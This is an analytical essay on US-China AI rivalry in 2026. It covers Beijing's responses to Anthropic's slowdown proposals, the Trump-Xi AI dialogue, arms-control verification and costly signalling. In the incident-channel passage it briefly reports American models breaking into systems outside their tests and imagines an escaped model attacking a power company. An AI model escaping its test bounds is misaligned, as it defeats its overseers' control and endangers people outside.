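The highest-ranking reply to the essay came from the Foreign Ministry. Asked about it on 14 September, spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together on AI (Associated Press, published by ABC News as *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

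Two Global Times articles differ on what Guo was responding to. *GT Economic Investigates* (Global Times, 2026) reports that he was asked about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American national security. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) describes him as responding to the "slow down" narrative. The first account fits his words better, because fearmongering and confrontation are odd names for a proposal to build AI more slowly. Guo rejected the claim that China is dangerous and gave no opinion on whether AI should slow down.

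A harsher statement from the Commerce Ministry probably had nothing to do with the essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan also remarked that Beijing was treating a company head's blog post as White House policy. But according to the article Stan relied on, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the ministry spoke days before the essay came out and was answering American accusations about distillation.

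The dates confirm this. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) carries the ministry's statement of 9 September, which came three days before the essay and used nearly the same phrase about hegemony. Chen and Li (2026) reported the statement that evening in the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The FBI and two other American agencies had just accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models. So the ministry was responding to the American government, and it did treat White House policy as such.

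The error makes Beijing look angrier about a call for restraint than it was, and it obscures the ministry's offer to talk. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as an excuse to suppress Chinese AI companies. In the same statement, it recalled that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI and said that China was willing to have a constructive discussion. Three days before Amodei's essay, Beijing was already combining threats with an offer to talk, much as Jervis advised states to do when they are unsure about a rival.

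Chinese officials also showed some concern about AI itself. The Associated Press noted that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks. Someone in his position could agree with much of Amodei's diagnosis while rejecting everything he wrote about China.

### Weakness or a trick

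The Global Times was much ruder than the Foreign Ministry. Its 13 September editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported the Global Times' view that the real aim behind the concern about safety was to curb Chinese AI. The Global Times speaks with less authority than a ministry and often takes a harsher line, so its tone is a poor guide to policy.

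The Global Times also trimmed a quotation from Amodei's essay. He had called China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", which ranks it first among autocracies. The article reported him as saying that China had "by far the most advanced AI capabilities", so readers who hadn't seen the essay might think the head of a leading American laboratory had said that China was ahead of the United States.

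The experts the newspaper interviewed gave several explanations for the call to slow down. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow its progress. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that companies gain from making AI sound more powerful and dangerous than it is, because once people believe AI will decide the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises.

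Liu describes a commercial motive for claiming that AGI is decisive, and people in Washington have said much the same. A Chinese official who agrees with him would see claims about an American lead as mostly salesmanship, and so would have less reason to fear that lead. This may be one reason such claims have provoked less Chinese effort than the spiral model would suggest.

Ma Jihua, another telecoms expert, came closest to the reasoning in the deterrence model. He told Qi that those in the lead want everyone else to slow down when staying ahead gets harder, and that the rapid improvement of Chinese models had made American companies nervous. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, similarly called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't bought them an overwhelming edge. Both men attributed the slowdown to pressure from their own side,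 as the rival does in the deterrence model.

Unlike the model's ambitious rival, they don't believe there has been any concession. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," Ma said. If he is right, China has no American pause to exploit. But his suspicion is a little hasty. A leader who is losing ground has a real interest in a truce, as Goldstein and Salib argue about evenly matched racers, and an offer is usually easier to believe when it serves the side making it.

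Zhou Mi works at a research academy under the Commerce Ministry, which puts him closer to the government than the others. He said Americans always assume that other countries would treat them the way they would treat other countries, so they expect any country that gets ahead to push them down. The usual error in the spiral model is to assume that others can see one's peaceful intentions, as Acheson did about America in 1949. Zhou thinks Americans instead project their own ruthlessness onto other countries.

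Amodei's writing gives Zhou some support. In 2024 Amodei proposed using a Western lead to make adversaries give up competing, and in 2026 he warned that China would use a lead to dominate the democracies. But Zhou's remark doesn't show that Beijing wouldn't also push others down if it got ahead, and Xi's talk of winning superiority gives Americans some reason to expect that it would. Ma assumes that no company would ever slow down voluntarily, which is the kind of assumption Zhou dislikes in Americans.

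The best argument for disbelief was financial. Global Times reporters pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion from the stock market, and that Amodei published his essay the day after those plans became public. The company had also promised more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years, $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda for computing power. OpenAI, whose chief executive endorsed the slowdown, had released a new model earlier that month. The reporters argued that a company that believed the frontier should move more slowly would act accordingly.

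Many Americans agreed. David Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture", an attempt by established companies to get rules that hurt their competitors, and the Global Times quoted him approvingly. A Chinese reader could reach the same conclusion without being hostile to America, or even very suspicious of it.

The day after the essay appeared, a DeepSeek employee expressed a more personal distrust in a blog post, which Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. The employee, Liu Shengyu, writes the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on chips, and he expects AI to match him at this within a year. He says he keeps working because other companies would develop the same models if he stopped, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He asks readers to imagine society if Anthropic controlled the world's most advanced AI forever, and says he doesn't trust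 it or OpenAI to share that AI cheaply with everyone.

Liu's post, which went viral in China, expresses both parts of the fear described by the spiral model, that someone could get a permanent lead and that they would abuse it. But the rivals he has in mind are companies, and his remedy is to give the best AI away. He also wrote the post to mark the release of a DeepSeek model, so he may not have been thinking about Amodei's essay.

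### Talks that went ahead anyway

On 25 September, eleven days after Guo's remarks about fearmongering, the White House published the results of a summit between Trump and Xi. The two governments agreed to hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

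The dialogue's name uses "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, which the White House said China had agreed to use. Agreeing to the term doesn't mean Xi's government accepts that superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is near or would be decisive.

Neither model easily explains why an agreement followed hostile words so quickly. A spiral theorist would expect China, if it felt threatened by the essay, to become more suspicious and harder to deal with. A deterrence theorist could say that Beijing bargained because Washington looked strong. Trump had just said that America was ahead, the chip controls were mostly still in place, and Anthropic had predicted in May that China would be most willing to talk when the American lead was large. But Global Times articles that month told readers that the lead was shrinking, and if Beijing believed this, it must have bargained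 for some reason other than feeling weak.

The order of events suggests that the diplomacy proceeded separately from the argument in the newspapers. The Commerce Ministry had already mentioned the agreement to hold talks on 9 September, so neither the essay nor the angry replies to it produced the dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials over the weekend before the summit. Beijing seems to have thought it could denounce Amodei's opinions without harming the talks.

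The agreement also required very little of either country, since a channel for incidents doesn't stop anyone from training a model. The channel could still be useful, particularly after a summer in which American models broke into systems outside their tests. If an escaped American model attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and a telephone call could prevent a war. An expansionist would want such a channel as much as a security seeker would, since neither gains from an accidental war.

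Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

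If China made the promise Bessent described, it would be the closest thing to mutual restraint in this period, because keeping humans in military decisions may slow those decisions down. But only the American side has mentioned the promise, so it would be hard to hold China to it. The Shenzhen talks count against a strong version of the spiral model, under which relations over AI should have steadily worsened. They count only slightly against the deterrence model, because an expansionist state can discuss guardrails while it catches up.

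### A six-week delay and a question about a pause

At the end of November, Anthropic did something closer to what the Global Times had demanded. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

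Anthropic acted alone and briefly, without making its delay conditional on China doing the same. The delay didn't obviously hurt the company with investors, since its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The Chinese analysts who had called the slowdown a story for the stock market could take that rise as confirmation. Because Anthropic became more valuable, the episode doesn't show that it would delay a model at a loss.

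Amodei's new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), again tied restraint to containment. He praised the White House for setting up the hotline with China but said the United States should go on "holding the line on export controls". He called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The White House had moved a little closer to his position on domestic policy. By his account, its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had already accepted.

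Amodei then said that he still opposed a pause by American companies alone, but that if there were "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", everyone should join it. He thought the chances were very low, especially of sustaining such a pause, but that people should try (The News International, *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026). A Chinese government could more easily accept a pause that binds everyone, because it doesn't require China to fall further behind. These remarks are therefore a better test of Chinese attitudes to restraint than the September essay was.

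On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China would agree to such a measure. Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026) ("Does China support countries working together to discuss a mechanism for pausing AI development?") reports that the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said Beijing had noted the remarks. She said that AI should benefit humanity, and that governments should judge carefully how much to regulate it and promptly improve the measures that keep it from getting out of control. She also said that China supported discussions and practical cooperation on AI safety at the United Nations and in other multilateral forums.

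Mao neither accepted nor rejected the proposal, and she didn't mention verification, which it would need in order to work. Her tone was nonetheless much milder than Guo's in September, perhaps partly because the two presidents had met twice in between. Guo had also been answering a claim that China would be dangerous if it led, while Mao was answering a proposal that treated China as a necessary partner. Two spokespeople's replies are very little evidence, but they suggest that Beijing objects more to containment than to slowing down.

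A government that believed AGI was close and decisive, and knew that it was behind, should have found a verifiable pause attractive, because the pause would stop the Americans before they won. Both an expansionist that expects to lose and a frightened security seeker would have this reason to want a pause, so an eager answer wouldn't have shown which of the two China was. Mao's lack of eagerness fits a government that doesn't expect anyone to win soon and would rather have rules negotiated at the United Nations than a pause designed in San Francisco. It also fits a government that thinks it is catching up and doesn't want to stop, which is how a deterrence theorist would read it.

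Beijing also had a practical reason to be vague. The United States government hadn't offered it a pause. Trump had rejected calls for one, saying it would give China an edge, and in September House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost America its competitive advantage. If Mao had said yes, she would have accepted a company's offer of a pause that Trump opposed, and American officials could have treated her answer as evidence that China had wanted a pause all along.

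## How a state could tell a fearful rival from an ambitious one

Mao Ning's answer about a pause could have come from a frightened government or an ambitious one, and so could most of what Beijing has said about AI. To learn a rival's motives, a government has to find something that one kind of rival would do much more often than the other. It could look at what the rival builds, how the rival's people interpret foreign moves, or what the rival is willing to give up.

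### Why AI hides its purpose

Jervis thought that if defensive weapons looked different from offensive ones, peaceful states could recognise each other by what they bought. States can rarely do this with AI, because the same chips can train a model for a supermarket or an army, and the same company may sell to both.

In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect AI to also make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no cabins, so it could look like a cargo vessel. A network of farm drones might become a military swarm in hours, whereas such conversions used to take months.

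Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), explain why this is a problem for arms control. A treaty has to let each country detect cheating without disclosing too many of its secrets. Detection is harder when military and civilian uses look alike. Disclosure is more dangerous when the technology runs all through a country's armed forces and economy, because inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others. They compared 24 technologies, from early firearms to hypersonic vehicles, and found that the prospects for agreement depended on both:

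| | Few uses | Many uses across the army and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to a treaty | Warships: countries can check from outside and keep inspectors out of shipyards |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel: inspectors have to go in, but they see little else | Satellites and cyber weapons: inspectors have to go in, and they would see too much |

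The last box is called the "dead zone". In 1978 the Carter administration tried to negotiate a ban on weapons that destroy satellites. The Soviets kept asking for the ban to include the Space Shuttle. The Americans considered the Shuttle civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections of spacecraft could create an unacceptable risk because of what else they would reveal. Yet in 1979 the two governments signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles, which suggests that hostility alone didn't prevent a deal on satellites.

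Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because any sign of what a system is for would probably lie deep in its code, and a government that showed its code to a rival might expose other weapons and commercial products. They therefore suggest restricting how countries behave, such as what they may attack, instead of what they may own. But nobody would learn of a violation until after the damage was done.

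If AGI is decisive, a rival would learn little about a state's intentions even if it could perfectly distinguish military AI from civilian AI. A company that automated AI research purely to make money would give its country the same lead as a military laboratory would, and the government could decide later how to use it. The rival would have to judge what that government might want in the future, which inspectors can't determine by examining a data centre.

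In the 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading countries and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI recognisable. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and make their reasoning easier to audit. Governments have separated technologies before, though sometimes by accident. In the 1960s both superpowers deployed missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved their missiles into underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

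An ambitious state would lose little by joining the cartel if it could mark some of its military systems and hide the rest. Vaynman and Volpe reply that rules make deception more difficult. Iran, for example, found it harder to hide its nuclear work because it had already accepted safeguards. But they also assume that no country will get far enough ahead in AI to reshape the world order. Someone who thinks AGI is decisive would reject that assumption and expect an ambitious state to go to great lengths to keep its best project secret.

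### Three inspections or seven

The computing power used to train large models is easier to see than what the models are for. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a treaty that would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size in advance. A large run takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide completely. Under the treaty, both countries could keep developing AI, but neither could easily surprise the other.

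Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, doubts that better monitoring tools would be enough to make such a treaty work. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year didn't ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

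Daley expects that, with AI, attempts to solve one problem will make another worse. A country that fears spying limits what inspectors can see. This leaves doubts about whether it is complying, and opponents of the treaty in the other country use those doubts to demand more access, which makes the first country more afraid of spying. Better data analysis helps inspectors catch cheating, but it also lets them learn more from records that look harmless. Governments also have to worry about what a future AI might learn from records they hand over today. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes designing the monitoring so that the inspected country can check what the inspectors collected and kept.

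He also points out that a country expecting a lasting lead would have no reason to warn its rivals. So if a leading country is willing to declare its training runs, that is a fairly good sign that it doesn't want to dominate. A refusal is harder to interpret, because a frightened country could refuse for fear of spies. A country that is behind might sign whatever its motives, since it would learn more than it gave away.

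### How blurred lines in China looked from Washington

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that how easily outsiders can recognise a technology's purpose depends on the country as well as the technology. If companies have to serve the state, or if civilian and military industry are closely connected, a foreign government can't easily tell what a harmless-looking product will be used for.

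Since the 1990s, Washington had approved exports to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly help its military. This required officials to tell civilian customers from military ones, which they increasingly found they couldn't do as Beijing drew companies, the state and the army closer together. In October 2022 the United States stopped relying on the distinction and restricted exports of advanced chips to all of China. The Commerce Department said that the Chinese army used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Officials insisted that they weren't trying to hold back China's economy, but a chip industry expert told the *New York Times* that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war.

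Kot's account describes a possible spiral that doesn't depend on claims about AGI. China connects its civilian and military industries, perhaps to modernise, and the United States can no longer tell them apart, so it restricts both. Chinese companies with no military business lose access to chips too. They may then rely more on their government, which would make them look even more like part of the military.

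The thesis covers only one country's policy towards one other, as Kot admits, so it can't rule out that American officials became afraid of China for other reasons and then started to see military ties in every Chinese company. Kot also warns against drawing too sharp a contrast between American markets and Chinese state capitalism. Vaynman and Volpe cite, as an example of openness, Anthropic's announcement in November 2024 that it had put its Claude model on a top-secret government network to help the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons assess risks. But a Chinese official who applied Kot's tests might take it as evidence that American AI companies work for the military.

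### Imagining the other side

People worried about a spiral often advise officials to put themselves in the rival's place. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested this advice in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), using parallel survey experiments on the American and Chinese publics.

*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes a 2016 survey that presented Chinese and American respondents with two conflicts, one in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii. Both groups attributed defensive motives to their own side and offensive motives to the other, as the spiral model predicts. Chinese respondents thought much worse of American intentions than Americans did of Chinese ones.

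The researchers also asked some respondents to first consider how the other side saw things. This made Americans more willing to reciprocate a conciliatory step, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate after the United States had backed down, because they took backing down as a sign of weakness.

The Chinese respondents therefore fit both models. They believed their own country was only defending itself, which is the usual belief in a spiral, but they responded to a concession much as the deterrence model predicts an ambitious rival would. A government that thought this way could sincerely fear its rival and still take advantage of the rival's restraint.

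One explanation is that people who imagine a rival's point of view rely on what they already believe about the rival. Abbe describes a money game with students in Zhejiang, China. Considering a partner's perspective made them send more money when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. Perspective-taking can also be helpful. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* found that it increased some Americans' support for a treaty. Abbe recommends looking for information that could prove one's picture of the rival wrong, instead of relying on imagination.

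Surveys of the public are an uncertain guide to how leaders would respond. Kertzer reviewed 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups. This is a reason to take the survey seriously, but it can't show that the Politburo would respond like the Chinese public. The survey also predates the pandemic and the chip controls. Abbe notes that 42% of Americans considered China an enemy by 2024, and suspects that Americans may now respond more like the Chinese respondents did.

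*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) reports surveys conducted in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. Respondents were prompted to think about things that theorists expect to reduce fear: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade, nuclear deterrence, and the fact that each side frightens the other. None of these prompts made people feel much safer. A survey prompt is far weaker than years of successful inspections, but the result suggests that explaining the security dilemma to people will do little to reduce it.

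*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about possible AI futures. Races often made the game world unstable, and players found it hard to sustain the international agreements they reached. Negotiators can use games like this to find problems they forgot to plan for. But the games provide very little evidence about what real governments want, because the designers choose the rules and someone playing China risks nothing by losing. The lessons also come from the people who ran the sessions, not from a controlled comparison.

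### How much a gesture should change a government's mind

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has studied how states that distrust each other can come to cooperate. He emphasises costly signals, which are actions that an ambitious state would be unlikely to take. How much a rival can learn about a state's motives from such an action depends on how much more often a fearful state would take it than an ambitious one.

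Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be fearful or ambitious. Fearful states make a certain gesture 80% of the time and ambitious ones 60% of the time. Out of 100 such rivals, 40 fearful ones and 30 ambitious ones would make it. If the rival makes the gesture, the chance that it is fearful rises only from 50% to 57% (40 out of 70), so the government has learned very little.

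If ambitious states make the gesture only 10% of the time, five of them will do so, and the chance that a state making the gesture is fearful rises to 40 out of 45, or 89%. In the earlier game, the frightened government needed a 90% chance that its rival would hold back. The chance of restraint after the gesture is below 89%, because a fearful rival may race anyway. If fearful states hold back nine times in ten and ambitious ones never do, the government should put the chance of restraint at 80%.

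| Gesture | Fearful states make it | Ambitious states make it | Chance the rival is fearful if it does | Chance the rival is fearful if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Costly mainly to ambitious states | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| Costly to everyone | 20% | 10% | 67% | 47% |

The last row shows why a sacrifice alone isn't enough to tell a fearful state from an ambitious one. Even a peaceful country will hesitate to make any gesture that slows it down if it thinks second place means ruin. If it makes no gesture, its rival learns almost nothing about its intentions. But if everyone expects fearful states to make the gesture, as in the middle row, a peaceful government that can't get it through its parliament will look ambitious.

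A second gesture that required a large sacrifice, with the same odds, would raise the chance that the rival is fearful to about 98%. It would take eight gestures that required little sacrifice to raise it above 90%, and only if each were independent evidence. They probably wouldn't be, because an ambitious government that makes one such gesture for show can easily make another.

The starting estimate matters too. An official who initially sees only a 20% chance that the rival is fearful should raise that estimate to 67% after the costly gesture that took the other official to 89%. This more doubtful official may still want to race when the other wants to sign a treaty, even though both have reasoned correctly from the same event.

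In principle, a peaceful state should be able to find a signal that it could send without too much risk but that an ambitious state would not send. Yoder and Haynes (2021), in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, tested this in a laboratory. Their participants cooperated less than the theory predicted, and whether a signal reassured them depended on how much trust there was beforehand. Groups may be even harder to persuade. In an experiment by Kertzer and three colleagues, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less in response to new information. The experiment did not test judgements of peaceful intentions, but governments usually make both kinds of judgement in groups.

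Neither government can learn much about the other from the incident channel agreed in September 2026, because a fearful rival and an ambitious one would both want it. Chinese companies' habit of publishing their models' weights looks more informative, since a country seeking a decisive lead would be giving away what it needed. But a company that is behind can win users this way, so an ambitious government might allow it for now. Publishing weights would be a much better signal if the companies kept doing it after they took the lead.

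### Steps that are safe with either kind of rival

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the superpowers to reduce tension without first trusting each other. One country would announce a series of small concessions, carry them out on schedule, and invite the other to respond, while keeping its ability to retaliate. If the other side reciprocated, the next steps could be larger. If it took advantage, the first country would respond firmly and could then try again.

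An ambitious state loses almost nothing in the early rounds of Osgood's plan. It can accept the concessions and give nothing back, though the other side then learns something about its motives while giving up little. A patient ambitious state could also reciprocate the small steps and wait for a large one to exploit. The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* proposes that the two countries start a similar process, but acknowledges that military competition and domestic politics make it extremely hard for either to begin.

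The best-known example of such steps came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991, without waiting for a treaty, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts and a one-year halt to Soviet nuclear tests.

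The American cuts made sense whether Moscow was fearful or ambitious. The United States kept plenty of long-range weapons, and the short-range ones had lost much of their purpose once the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe had collapsed. After the coup attempt in Moscow that August, Bush also had good reason to want Soviet warheads out of the field and under central control. Gorbachev's reply was limited evidence of his motives. An ambitious Soviet government would have given up some useful weapons by keeping the promise, but without inspections it could have kept them in secret. American officials later accused Russia of not honouring all of its commitments.

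Steps that are safe to take without trust are often poor signals of peaceful intent, because an ambitious state may also be able to take them without losing much. The exceptions are steps that give up something only an ambitious state wants. For example, an agreement that prevents surprise breakthroughs could ruin an ambitious state's whole plan, while a peaceful state would give up little beyond the information inspectors gather.

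A state can take some safe steps without its rival's agreement. Frelinger and Mueller proposed making the American AI industry more resilient, and Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, recommends getting better at identifying who is behind a covert attack. Both steps would make sabotage less attractive to an ambitious China without giving a fearful China much new to worry about. Mueller also advises Washington not to oversell AGI's military potential while the United States is ahead of an insecure rival, though he admits that the government has a small voice here compared with companies that need to attract investors. He doesn't expect restraint to change China's view quickly, because people who suspect a country can nearly always find support for their suspicions in what it says or does.

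On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and nobody could pass one without showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits.

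If both countries' laboratories joined and the limits held, an ambitious state would lose its chance of a decisive lead, which is what it wants most. A security seeker would lose some economic benefits but would no longer have to fear its rival's lead. The proposal is therefore a better test of motives than an incident channel or most of Osgood's small steps.

Agreeing to limits on AI would be a better test of the United States' motives than of China's. A country that is behind gives up nothing until it reaches the limit, and it can catch up while the leader waits there. An ambitious China might therefore join readily and leave once it had caught up. If the limits held back only American companies for a year or two, a deterrence theorist would call them a one-sided concession to China.

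Perplexity is also a doubtful measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. An ambitious government could keep its laboratories under the limit while their models became much more powerful. The proposed agreement is among laboratories, so a military project outside it might face no limit.

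Inspectors would have to catch a cheating country before it finished training its model, because, as Daley points out, detection after that comes too late to serve as a warning. Setting the early limits close to what both countries' models can already do could make cheating less dangerous. A cheating country would then gain a few months' advantage at most, and each government could see how the other behaved before the stakes rose. But limits that low would stop the leading American companies almost at once, and the companies would have to accept this before learning anything about China's motives.
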